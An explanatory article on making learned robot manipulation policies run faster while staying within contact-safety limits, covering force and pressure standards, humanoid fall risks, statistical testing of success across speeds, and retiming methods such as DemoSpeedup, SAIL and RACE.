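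The pressure limits come from a study in which 100 volunteers reported when pressure began to hurt. DGUV uses the third quartile of their answers, so about three quarters of them would have felt some pain at the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. The higher allowance for impacts also comes from the literature. DGUV considers these values conservative enough. The Fraunhofer slides distinguish values verified with volunteers from unverified ones taken from the literature.

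The limits can be turned into a permitted speed by solving the impact equation for v. For the 4-kilogram arm and the hand on the table:

v = F / √(m × k) = 280 / √(4 × 75,000) ≈ 0.51 metres per second

The brief first peak is allowed to reach 280 newtons, but because the robot has trapped the hand, the force that follows has to stay below 140 newtons. The 160 newtons from the controller example would exceed that limit even if the first impact were acceptable.

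The same arm may hit a chest at up to 0.89 metres per second, because DGUV represents the chest with a softer spring of 25 newtons per millimetre. If the gripper carries a 2-kilogram part, the permitted speed for the trapped hand drops to 0.42 metres per second. The pressure limit for the back of the hand is 190 newtons per square centimetre, or 380 for an impact, so a narrow edge that touches half a square centimetre may exert at most 190 newtons in an impact. That reduces the permitted speed of the unloaded arm to 0.35 metres per second. No useful speed would meet the pressure limit if the arm held a knife.

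If the gripper moved at 0.25 metres per second in the demonstrations, the limit of 0.51 metres per second allows a speed factor of about 2. Where the gripper could trap someone's hand, the limit rules out a factor of 3 even if the policy succeeds just as often at that speed. The calculation is only an estimate, and DGUV expects installers to measure the actual force and pressure with a fixed instrument unless they already have reliable data for that kind of contact.

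ISO's draft standard *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* would also limit the energy of contact with moving machinery. It would allow up to 0.18 joules per square centimetre for its mildest class of impact. To stay within that limit, the 4-kilogram arm would have to spread its energy over at least 2.8 square centimetres at 0.5 metres per second, and at least 11 square centimetres at 1 metre per second.

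### Why the limits hold whatever the policy predicts

Safety-rated parts of the robot's controller enforce the speed and force limits, and the policy can't override them. DGUV requires these functions to meet a reliability class (category 3, performance level d) in which no single fault may disable the protection and dangerous failures must occur less than once per million hours. An overconfident policy in an unfamiliar situation can command 2 metres per second, but the safety controller will stop the arm once it exceeds the permitted speed.

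A policy's learned habit of slowing down near people doesn't justify a higher speed limit. When technicians measure contact forces, DGUV requires them to switch off any speed or force restriction that isn't a safety function, or to assume the worst case. The same reasoning applies to a learned monitor, which may prevent many accidents but also misses failures. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the monitor has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, its developer would need about 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure.

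These guarantees depend on the robot not changing after it is measured. DGUV warns that a new program, a new part, a crash, or wear in the joints and brakes can change the contact forces, and calls for yearly inspections. If worn brakes reduced the deceleration in the earlier example from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance at 1 metre per second would grow from 0.55 to 0.63 metres.

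This procedure is hard to apply to learned policies. DGUV's guide assumes that an engineer plans the robot's path, keeps it away from sensitive parts of the body and measures a few likely contacts. A diffusion policy can take a different path on every attempt, and in an unfamiliar situation it may take one that nobody has seen. The installer therefore has to assume that the arm can reach any point inside its safety-rated boundaries, at any speed up to the limit. A retrained policy should probably count as a new program, even if the task stays the same.

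### Robots that can fall over

Cutting the power to a fixed arm usually makes it safer, because its brakes hold it in place. A humanoid stays upright only by making constant small corrections, so it may fall over if its power is cut. If a 70-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 550 joules, roughly a thousand times the kinetic energy of the 4-kilogram arm at 0.5 metres per second. Walking slowly barely reduces this energy, because the robot has only about 9 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 metres per second. A safe stop may require the robot to keep balancing until it has knelt or sat down.

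Most existing standards assume robots that are fixed or stable without active control, according to the engineers' association IEEE (2025). BSI, the British standards body, describes the gap this leaves for industrial robots that balance. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots excludes industrial workplaces.

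A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. Development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the work. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists the standard as a committee draft covering robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they move on legs, on wheels or by other means.

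Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but that none of five relevant ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots had been published. Manufacturers may therefore have to show that their humanoids are safe with no dedicated international standard to follow.

China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They also set minimum performance requirements, such as stable walking at 1 metre per second on flat ground and at least 85% success in grasping fragile or easily deformed objects. Keeping to the recommended speed limits the energy of a walking collision but does little to reduce the danger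 of a fall. In August, Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on safety governance.

### What Google DeepMind adds in Gemini Robotics

Some developers also train their models to recognise danger. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new VLA, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, the model controlled the arms and hands of the humanoid Apollo 2 and succeeded in 96% of its pick-and-pack operations, according to *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026). At that rate, 400 of every 10,000 operations would fail, though the figure doesn't show how many of those failures would cause damage.

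Google DeepMind released a new safety test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, on the same day. It measures whether a robot system resists unsafe instructions disguised as routine tasks, not how hard the robot hits something by accident. The company also reported 99.5% resistance to such manipulation, but EconoTimes notes that this figure is for Gemini 4 Argon, a simulation engine used in developing Gemini Robotics 2.5, and that the company did not identify it as a score on the new test.

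Google DeepMind described its measures against physical harm in more detail for the previous version, in July. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the company combines conventional physical safety measures with AI safeguards. A separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, detects people nearby and can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halted a humanoid.

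This kind of stop is useful, but it can't replace the safety-rated limits. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also makes users responsible for operating the models safely, since the company has not tested them on every robot. Unless someone certifies the feature as a safety function, an installer following DGUV's rules would have to calculate the permitted speed without relying on it. This will matter more as the robots get faster, and Parada says their movement speed still needs to improve.

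### Broken goods, spills and worn gears

Contact limits protect people, but a force that is acceptable on a hand can crush an egg or a paper cup. The 4-kilogram arm moving at 0.5 metres per second has as much energy as a 300-gram drinking glass dropped from 17 centimetres. At 1 metre per second, the equivalent drop is 68 centimetres.

A barista robot could also spill coffee without hitting anything, even if it stays well within every limit for contact with people. When a cup accelerates sideways, the surface of the liquid tilts. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, a steady acceleration of 1 metre per second squared raises the liquid by 4 millimetres at the rim. Acceleration grows with the square of the speed factor, so speeding up the same motion by a factor of 2 raises the liquid by 16 millimetres, and a factor of 3 raises it by 37 millimetres, before any sloshing.

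Wear is harder to notice. In the earlier example of a shoulder joint, doubling the speed raised the torque from 35 to 50 newton-metres. By the usual formula, a ball bearing's life is inversely proportional to the cube of its load. If those torques were typical of the whole motion and the load on the bearings rose in proportion, the bearings would last for about a third as many cups. The robot also stacks twice as many cups per hour, so they would wear out in about a sixth of the time. Any calculation of what the extra speed is worth should include the cost of replacing them.

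There is little public evidence of injuries or damage caused by learned controllers, particularly for policies that somebody has sped up. The experiments described so far mainly report success rates and completion times, so a robot that chips a cup but still stacks it may count as a success. The can that flew out of the workspace in tests by Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues was simulated, so it caused no damage. Factory accident records are also a poor guide because, as Rachman and colleagues note, most of the roughly 5 million industrial robots in use are single-purpose machines that repeat the same task. Versatile learned robots have been in use for much less time, so a short list of accidents would be weak evidence of how safe they are at higher speeds.

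## Measuring success at each speed and choosing one

The contact limits set a maximum speed, such as the speed factor of about 2 for the 4-kilogram arm and the trapped hand. Below that maximum, the best speed depends on how often the policy succeeds at each speed and how serious a failure would be. Nobody can reliably calculate the success rates in advance, so the installer has to run the task at several speeds and count the successes. Plotting the success rate against the speed factor gives the policy's speed–success curve.

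### Running the test

An evaluation needs a written definition of success before the robot runs. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them judged the attempt a failure and one judged it a success. The paper recommends that the designer of the behaviour write the definition and somebody else score the attempts, which exposes any ambiguity. A fast robot probably produces more of these borderline cases.

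The definition of success should also include the time limit. A limit that suits the original speed would fail half-speed attempts that were merely slow, so it has to leave enough time for the slowest speed in the test. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, fixes the deadlines, the success test and the random seeds before comparing policies, and doesn't retune the timing for individual policies.

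The test should include speeds both slower and faster than the original. Slowing down made the replays by Jing and colleagues less reliable, and *FreeSpeed* (2026) also reports substantial losses from slowing down on real robots. Similarly, in *SWEEP-Bench* (2026), where objects move on a conveyor belt, six models did best at intermediate belt speeds. The test should also include any reduced speed that a safety rule requires near people.

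Testers should use the same starting positions at every speed. Kress-Gazit's group compared two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions. Both policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who used the easy positions for slow attempts and the hard one for fast attempts would mistake the effect of starting position for an effect of speed.

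*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a practical way to avoid this. The tester sees the desired scene laid over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. The robot then runs every policy from that starting position, in random order, before the tester sets up the next position. The same method works for comparing speeds, and it spreads any change in lighting or motor temperature evenly across them.

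Such changes can be large. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four of the starting positions. After the lab was reorganised, it failed in all 8 attempts from the same positions. If the slow attempts had come before the reorganisation and the fast ones after it, the higher speed would have seemed to cause the failures.

The Toyota testers also didn't know which policy was running. Speed is hard to hide from someone watching the robot, but a second person can often score the attempt from a photograph of the final state.

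For each attempt, the tester should record the commanded speed factor, the measured duration and the last stage the robot completed. Duration matters for failures too, because a robot that struggles for a minute before giving up takes up more time than one that drops the cup at once. The last completed stage can change how we judge a policy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a pancake-flipping policy that succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. Nearly all its failures happened when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards.

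### Why ten attempts settle little

Suppose a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts at double speed. A policy with a true success rate of 50% would do at least that well 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would do no better 7% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence of whether the policy is good or poor.

A Wilson interval turns the count into a range of plausible success rates. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of attempts, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are

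(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p × (1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 successes in 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0.40 to 0.89. About 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the interval for every possible result out of ten. It runs from 0.60 to 0.98 for 9 successes and from 0.72 to 1.00 for 10, so a policy that succeeds in all ten trials could still have a true failure rate above 25%.

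*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) calculates how many attempts it takes to narrow the interval in the worst case, when the success rate is near 50%.

| Margin of error | Attempts needed at each speed |
|---|---|
| ±20 percentage points | 21 |
| ±15 | 39 |
| ±10 | 93 |
| ±5 | 381 |

Few experiments are that large. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands, of which 89 included a real robot. Nineteen of the 89 did not report the number of attempts. Among 39 papers that stated a number for each task or condition, the most common number was ten attempts. The Toyota researchers ran 50 attempts per policy and condition on real robots and 200 in simulation, and they warn of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

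Comparing two speeds takes more attempts than measuring one. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 attempts per policy, and the same arithmetic applies to two speeds. Testing both speeds from the same starting positions can reduce the number. To tell 50% from 70%, Abuelsamen calculates 93 attempts on each side without this matching, but only 57 with it if the two outcomes differ for 30% of the starting positions.

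At one attempt per minute, 93 attempts at each of five speeds would take almost eight hours. A faster plan is to run about 20 at each speed to find where success drops, then about 100 at the two or three speeds worth considering. The second-round count has to exclude the first-round attempts. If the true success rate were 80% at all five speeds, the best of the five scores from 20 attempts would average about 90% by luck. For a similar reason, the tester shouldn't stop as soon as the results look good. Stopping early requires a statistical test designed for it, and a Wilson interval is not valid in that case.

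### ParcelStow, a test across seven speeds

Clinton Enwerem, John Baras and Calin Belta measured a full speed–success curve in September 2026. Their study, *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, introduces a simulated task called ParcelStow. A humanoid with a fixed base picks up a 120-gram parcel, turns it by 90 degrees, carries it 33 centimetres and pushes it into an open-fronted box with 10 millimetres to spare on each side. An attempt succeeds only if, after the hand lets go, the parcel stays in the box, stops moving and is within 10 degrees of the correct orientation.

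Reaching for the parcel, grasping it and waiting for it to settle at the end take 6.3 seconds at every speed. Only the phases in between speed up. If s is the speed factor,

cycle time = 6.3 + 7.8/s seconds

The demonstrations came from a scripted expert, a program that moves the hand through fixed waypoints. It ran 300 times at random speed factors between 0.5 and 2, and the 297 successful runs became the training data. The main learner was ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which here predicts 100 actions at a time and averages overlapping predictions. Its inputs include the joint positions, the exact position of the parcel, the forces on the fingertips and the requested speed factor.

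Enwerem's group ran 100 attempts at each speed, with the same 100 starting positions for every speed and policy.

| Speed factor | Cycle time | Realised speed-up | Expert | Best ACT policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.9 s | 0.64 | 100% | 84% |
| 1 | 14.1 s | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 11.5 s | 1.23 | 99% | 91% |
| 2 | 10.2 s | 1.38 | 84% | 53% |
| 2.25 | 9.8 s | 1.44 | 80% | 36% |
| 2.5 | 9.4 s | 1.50 | 29% | 0% |
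| 3 | 8.9 s | 1.58 | 0% | 0% |

Testing only at the original speed would miss how far the policy falls short of the expert at other speeds. At a factor of 2, the policy trails by 31 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 18 to 44. It also loses 16 points at half speed, where the expert loses none. Both speeds lie at the edges of the training range, so the policy saw fewer similar demonstrations there than in the middle. This may partly explain the results, but the study didn't test it.

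Failures were not confined to a few hard starting positions. At a factor of 2, only the expert succeeded from 42 positions, and only the ACT policy succeeded from 11. Their outcomes therefore differed at 53 positions, compared with about 48 expected if the outcomes were unrelated, so using the same positions for both did not make this comparison more precise. It did ensure that the expert and the policy faced equally hard starts.

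Two other ACT policies, trained on the same data and differing only in their random initial parameters, did worse at the original speed. They succeeded 70% and 62% of the time at a factor of 1, and 36% and 14% at a factor of 2. Their final training losses were 0.0403 and 0.0405, against 0.0388 for the best policy, so a small difference in loss accompanied a gap of at least 30 percentage points in success. An installer who retrains a policy can't assume that the old curve of success against speed still applies, even with the same demonstrations and settings.

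A diffusion policy succeeded in 68%, 73% and 54% of attempts at speed factors of 1, 1.5 and 2. At double speed, it beat the best ACT policy by one point, a difference too small to be meaningful over 100 attempts. DAgger, a method in which the expert labels situations the learner encounters, never succeeded more than 3 times in 100.

More demonstrations helped at the original speed but hardly at double speed. With 50, 100 and 297 demonstrations, the best ACT configuration succeeded 27%, 44% and 100% of the time at the original speed, and 46%, 44% and 53% of the time at double speed. This is weak evidence that extra data doesn't help at high speed, because each training set produced only one policy and random initialisation alone can change the success rate by more than 30 percentage points.

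### Where the fast attempts failed

According to the stage records, most failures happened at the box. At a factor of 2, the best ACT policy picked up and lifted the parcel in all 100 attempts and reached the position just before insertion in 94. Of its 47 failures, 35 were misaligned parcels, 10 were jams, one was a slip in the hand, and one was a timeout. All 16 of the expert's failures were jams.

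The arm was far from its speed limit, with the fastest joint reaching about 11% of its maximum velocity in the median attempt. The researchers didn't record torque or tracking error, so they can't rule out the other causes of inaccuracy at speed. For the expert, the smallest orientation error before insertion rose from 2.2 degrees at the original speed to 7.6 at a factor of 2 and 10.3 at 2.5, just past the 10-degree tolerance. An arm that trails its target could produce this pattern. It would also explain why success falls steeply between 2.25 and 2.5, since a small additional error there turns many narrow successes into failures.

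To test whether the ACT policy was losing its grip on the parcel, Enwerem's group let it do the grasping, then replaced its commands with the expert's motion. The hand kept hold of the parcel on the way to the box every time. But at a factor of 2, only 64 of these attempts succeeded, against 95 when the expert had also done the grasping. The state in which the policy left the hand and parcel may therefore have caused later failures, even though the grasping phase never speeds up. Failed attempts had larger offsets from the expert's grasp (typically 5.5 millimetres, against 3.9 for successes), but the two groups overlapped too much for the offset to predict the outcome.

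The study also tested the force-closure margin, a standard measure of grasp quality. A grasp has force closure if the fingers can resist a push or twist in any direction, and the margin measures how strongly they can resist. None of the 414 grasps without force closure led to a completed task. Among the rest, a larger margin did not reliably mean a better chance of success. A single model fitted to predict success from the margin at all speeds had a calibration error of 0.31 on new data, meaning that its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 31 percentage points. Any monitor that uses such a measure therefore needs to be tested at each speed.

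ParcelStow is one simulated task with fixed friction, starting positions that vary by only a centimetre in each direction, and no camera images. A real robot has to estimate the parcel's position from images, which probably adds errors. Enwerem and colleagues have since added upright placement and peg insertion to the released benchmark, but their paper gives results only for the parcel task. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for another robot, but the method still applies.

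### From the curve to a speed

Suppose ParcelStow were a real packing station and the robot could begin a new attempt as soon as the last one ended. With a success rate p and a cycle time T in seconds, it would produce

successes per hour = 3,600 × p / T

For the best ACT policy, that comes to 255 at a factor of 1, 285 at 1.5 and 187 at 2. Doubling the speed would increase attempts from 255 to 353 an hour but lower output by more than a quarter. If failures have no consequences beyond lost time, 1.5 is the best of the tested speeds.

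Failures usually do cost something, because somebody has to remove the jammed parcel and reset the robot. If c is the time that each failure adds, the average attempt takes T + (1 − p) × c seconds, and

successes per hour = 3,600 × p / (T + (1 − p) × c)

*SuperSuit* (2026) also counts time lost to timeouts, safety stops and resets when calculating effective throughput. The table applies the formula to the ACT policy.

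| Speed factor | Successes per hour if c = 0 | If c = 15 s | If c = 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 138 | 124 | 96 |
| 1 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 1.5 | 285 | 255 | 194 |
| 2 | 187 | 111 | 50 |

The lead of 1.5 over 1 disappears at about 15 seconds. For any two speeds A and B, where B is faster but less reliable, the break-even cost is

c = (p_B × T_A − p_A × T_B) / (p_A − p_B)

Here that is (0.91 × 14.1 − 1.00 × 11.5) / 0.09, or 14.8 seconds. A negative result would mean that the faster speed is worse even if failures add no extra time.

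How long a reset takes depends on the site. In the real-robot sessions in *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a requested reset took 8.8 seconds. With resets of that length, the ACT policy would make 267 successes an hour at a factor of 1.5, still slightly more than the 255 at the original speed. If the parcel falls on the floor and somebody has to walk over, a minute is more realistic, and the original speed would then produce clearly more successes an hour.

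The break-even time for clearing a failure is also uncertain, because it depends on a measured success rate. The Wilson interval for 91 successes in 100 attempts runs from 84% to 95%. The break-even time is about 2 seconds at 84% and 38 seconds at 95%. If a failure takes between 2 and 38 seconds to clear, even 100 attempts at each speed don't show which speed is better. In that case, an installer should either run more attempts or stay at the original speed, which has fewer failures.

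A failure that breaks something costs money as well as time. If a success earns V and a failure destroys goods worth D, the quantity to maximise is

earnings per hour = 3,600 × (p × V − (1 − p) × D) / (T + (1 − p) × c)

In the ParcelStow example, even if clearing a failure took no time, the robot would earn more at its original speed if the damage from a failure (D) exceeded 1.05 times what a success brings in (V). A robot that packs glassware for a few cents per item easily meets that condition.

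### Failures that a throughput figure hides

The scripted expert would produce 310 successes an hour at a factor of 1.5 and 295 at a factor of 2.25, again ignoring the time to clear failures. Throughput differs by only 5%, but comparing throughput alone would miss the rise in failures from 3 an hour to 74. At the higher factor, a person would have to step in more than once a minute.

*Practice Is Not Free* gives a small real example comparing two ways of running a robot's practice sessions. The first needed 50 seconds of robot time per success and the second needed 57, about 15% more. Human time per success was 2.3 seconds for the first and 10.4 for the second, more than four times as much. That ratio is rough because there were only 11 interventions in total, but measuring only robot time would have missed most of the difference between the two methods.

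Some throughput measures subtract a penalty for failures. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* describes SAIL's measure as deducting an amount based on the time limit. That amount may not reflect how much harm a failure does at a particular site, so reporting the success rate and the failures per hour alongside the throughput is safer.

An installer can also set a limit on failures and then choose the speed with the highest output that stays within it. With a limit of 10 failures an hour, the expert could run at a factor of 1.5, but the ACT policy could run only at the original speed. Even at that speed, the policy's 100 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate as high as almost 4%, or about 9 failures an hour. To lower that upper estimate to 1%, the policy would have to succeed about 380 times in a row, which takes an hour and a half at 14.1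 seconds per attempt.

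## Speeding up the easy parts and slowing for the delicate ones

A single speed factor has to suit the most delicate moment of the whole task. If a robot can carry a cup at triple speed but can set it down only at the original speed, a factor of 3 ruins the placement and a factor of 1 wastes time on the carrying. Varying the speed during an attempt avoids this dilemma, although the delicate phases still limit the gain. If they take up a share f of the original time and everything else runs s times faster,

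realised speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

If the delicate parts take 30% of the original task time, tripling the speed of the easy parts, such as carrying, makes the whole task 1.9 times as fast. Even if the easy parts took no time, the task would be only 3.3 times as fast.

An engineer can vary the speed by changing the demonstrations, changing how fast each chunk is played back, adding a second program that sets the pace of a finished policy, or giving the policy an extra input. These options need very different amounts of retraining and robot time. Researchers disagree about which phases have to be slow.

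### Retiming the demonstrations

An operator can carry a cup along many paths but has almost no choice in how to lower it onto the rims of two others. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue et al., 2025) uses this difference to find the delicate phases. It first trains an ordinary policy on the original recordings. For each recorded frame, it samples many predictions from that policy and computes their entropy, a measure of how widely they spread. A clustering algorithm groups neighbouring low-entropy frames into precise phases, and the remaining frames count as casual. The method then drops some of the recorded actions, a larger share in the casual phases, and trains a new policy on the rest. According to Oh and colleagues, the original implementation speeds up precise phases by a factor of 2 and casual phases by a factor of 4.

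Thinning would normally discard many of the recorded images too. For a speed factor of 4, Guo and colleagues keep every image in the training data by making four thinned copies of each stretch, each starting one frame later than the last.

On 11 simulated tasks, an ACT policy succeeded 77% of the time at the original pace. Thinning every predicted chunk to double speed, without retraining, gave a 69% success rate and an actual speed-up of 1.7 times. Retraining on the DemoSpeedup data gave 82% and a speed-up of 2.1 times. DemoSpeedup attributes the higher success rate to the shorter sequence of decisions, which leaves fewer chances for errors to build up. All three success rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because for nine of the tasks they use each policy's best result from any point in training.

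Li and colleagues found a case where the entropy rule picks the wrong phases. In their simulated can task, merging steps only in the low-entropy half of the data gave 87% success. Merging only in the high-entropy half, as DemoSpeedup recommends, produced the 34-point loss mentioned earlier. High entropy marked the long transport movements, where the operators were already using most of the movement the controller allows. This was a reimplementation on simple policies, so it doesn't overturn the results of Guo's group, but it shows that a phase can require little precision and still have no room for more speed.

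Li's group proposes merging steps only within the controller's limit, regardless of how delicate the steps are, as in the experiment described earlier. With a cap of two steps per merge, retrained policies became both faster and more reliable.

| Simulated task | Original success | Success after merging | Steps per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 92% | 96% | 110 → 92 |
| Fitting a nut over a peg | 62% | 76% | 168 → 115 |
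| Hanging up a tool | 16% | 24% | 536 → 339 |

To check whether the choice of steps mattered, the researchers raised the cap to four and compared the rule with the same number of random merges. Random merging lowered success from 96% to 84% on the can task and from 23% to 10% on the tool task, but made little difference on the nut task.

The rule can use only the allowance that the operators left unused, so demonstrations from a machine that already used 95% of it barely changed. On a small pretrained VLA, the rule lowered success from 87% to 71%, though doubling the speed uniformly lowered it further, to 49%. Keeping every command within the controller's limit therefore seems necessary for reliable speed but isn't sufficient.

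### Borrowing the pace of faster people

Another option is to copy the timing of people doing the task by hand instead of by remote control. Oh and colleagues filmed people straightening a rope and moving a small tower of blocks, and divided both the human and the robot recordings into four phases: approach, grasp, manipulation and release. The speed factor for each phase is the number of robot frames divided by the number of human frames. The retrained policy's success rate was 25 percentage points higher than at the original pace, averaged over the two tasks, and successful attempts took 36.5% less time. Speed helps with the rope because a quick swing straightens it.

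The resulting pace is still slower than a person's, because the cameras recorded people at about 20 frames per second and the robot at about 10. If a phase takes a person 2 seconds and the robot 8, the frame counts are 40 and 80. The speed factor is then 2, so the retimed phase still takes 4 seconds.

*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* extends the idea to paths that no fast demonstrator followed. Its speed prior is a model that predicts how fast a person would cover each 2 centimetres of a 32-centimetre stretch of the gripper's path, based on the path's shape, the images along it and the written instruction. The researchers trained it on two large datasets: DROID, in which operators controlled robots remotely, and FastUMI-100K, in which people moved a gripper by hand. They then retimed the DROID recordings to the handheld pace and trained a VLA on them.

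Keeping only the fastest recordings did not work nearly as well. A policy trained on the fastest 16,609 of 74,546 DROID episodes, whose pace was 1.5 times the average, ran only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all of them. In a cup-stacking test on a real robot, a policy trained on the fastest quarter of the recordings succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts. That quarter held only 16% of the frames, so a shortage of data may explain the failures. A policy trained on all the recordings, retimed to the pace of that quarter, succeeded 29 times and took 3.50 seconds when running at its higher learned pace. Without retiming, the policy also succeeded 29 times but took 6.02 seconds.

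The speed prior also suggests that grasping doesn't have to be slow. It sped up the arm by a factor of 1.57 near grasps and releases, but by only 1.28 in transit. Remote operators hesitate before closing the gripper, while people holding the gripper in their hand hesitate less. Much of the slowness in the most delicate phases may therefore come from remote control rather than the task.

### The four parts of SAIL

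SAIL, the system behind the cup-stacking attempt at the start, combines changes to the policy, the controller and the timing. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues built it from four parts, all of which act during one cycle of the loop.

**Consistent predictions.** Two consecutive chunks may disagree, and a fast arm jerks when it switches between them. SAIL therefore makes a free prediction from the current view and a conditioned one that also takes in the next few actions of the old plan. At each refinement step, it combines them:

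guided prediction = free prediction + w × (conditioned prediction − free prediction)

The result follows the old plan when w = 1 and is unaffected by it when w = 0. SAIL sets w to 0 if the hand has strayed too far from its target, because the old plan no longer fits the situation. The limit was 2 centimetres in most of the simulated tasks. Removing this part lowered the success rate by 2 to 7 percentage points.

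**Reachable targets.** The policy predicts positions that the hand reached in the demonstrations, and a stiffer controller tracks them. This part matters most on the precise Square task, where the arm fits a square nut over a peg. Training on commanded positions instead lowered success there from 86% to 31%.

Before training, a program approximates each recorded path with straight segments. Intricate motion needs many short segments, so a clustering algorithm finds where the segment endpoints are close together and labels those stretches as critical. The policy learns to predict this label along with each action. A simpler version treats any opening or closing of the gripper as critical. The robot then uses a slow setting for critical stretches and a fast one for the rest, both chosen by the researchers for each task. In simulation, the slow setting ranged from a speed factor of 5 for lifting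 a cube to 1 for the Square task.

The arm keeps executing the old chunk while the computer works out the next one, and SAIL caps the speed at the delay limit derived earlier.

### What SAIL gained

The simulated tests compared SAIL with the original policy and with a naive version that played that policy's actions faster. Each cell in the last two columns gives the success rate and the realised speed-up over the demonstrations.

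| Task | Original policy | Naive fast policy | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% | 95%, 1.59 | 100%, 3.98 |
| Can | 97% | 87%, 2.48 | 92%, 3.20 |
| Square | 83% | 55%, 2.20 | 86%, 1.18 |
| Stack | 100% | 98%, 2.28 | 98%, 3.47 |
| Mug clean-up | 68% | 56%, 1.74 | 72%, 2.09 |

The headline speed-up of 4 comes from lifting a cube, the easiest task. On Square, naive acceleration cut success from 83% to 55%. SAIL avoided that loss mainly by giving up most of the speed, which left a speed-up of 1.18. With the slow setting at 1 and the fast setting between 3 and 5, the formula at the start of this section implies that the robot treated about four fifths of the task as critical. Without variable speed, SAIL reached a speed-up of 3.01 on Square, but its success rate fell to 64%.

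Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues mainly use "throughput-with-regret", which is the average score over all attempts. A success that takes t seconds scores 1/t, and a failure scores −1/t_max, where t_max is the time limit. On Square, the naive policy fails 45% of the time but scores 0.15, higher than SAIL, which fails 14% of the time and scores 0.13. SAIL without variable speed scores highest, at 0.25.

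The ranking follows from the small penalty for failure. The naive policy's average success takes 3.42 seconds and earns 0.29 points. A failure deducts only 0.025 points if the time limit is 40 seconds, which would roughly reproduce the published scores, so one success makes up for almost 12 failures. The formula from the previous section gives a more useful comparison because it includes the time to clear a failure. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the naive policy produces more successes per hour than SAIL only when clearing a failure takes less than about 2 seconds. For SAIL without variable speed, the break-even time is about 9 seconds.

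On real robots, the researchers commanded a speed factor of 5 and ran each method ten times on each of seven tasks.

| Task | Naive fast policy | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 1 of 10, 1.85 | 4 of 10, 1.76 |
| Wiping a board | 9 of 10, 2.34 | 7 of 10, 3.26 |
| Putting a bowl in an oven | 9 of 10, 2.26 | 10 of 10, 2.54 |
| Folding a shirt | 1 of 10, 2.08 | 3 of 10, 2.22 |
| Plating fruit | 6 of 10, 1.66 | 8 of 10, 2.67 |
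| Packing rubber chicken breasts | 4 of 10, 1.25 | 9 of 10, 2.30 |
| Serving with two arms | 4 of 10, 1.43 | 7 of 10, 2.39 |

SAIL succeeded in 48 of the 70 attempts and the naive policy in 34, which is reasonable evidence that SAIL is the better way to run fast. But its largest speed-up, 3.26, came on the one task where it succeeded less often than the naive policy. The comparison also omits the original policy at its original speed, so an installer can't tell whether 4 successes in 10 at stacking cups is far fewer than the slow policy would have managed or about the same.

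### Playing each chunk as fast as the motors allow

SAIL's two speed settings need tuning for every task. RACE, which Kim, Kim and Lim (2026) present in *Time Optimal Execution of Action Chunk Policies Beyond Demonstration Speed*, calculates the speed from the arm's limits instead. Its policy also predicts reached positions. For each chunk, a program draws a smooth curve through these positions and works backwards from the end, finding the range of speeds at each point from which the arm can still complete the curve within its torque and velocity limits. It then works forwards and picks the highest speed in the range at each point. If no solution exists, for example because the arm is already moving too fast for a sharp turn, the robot returns to the original pace until it reaches the next position.

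A sharp bend where one chunk replaces another requires a lot of torque, so RACE samples several candidate chunks and picks the one whose path bends least. This lets the arm switch to it while moving fast.

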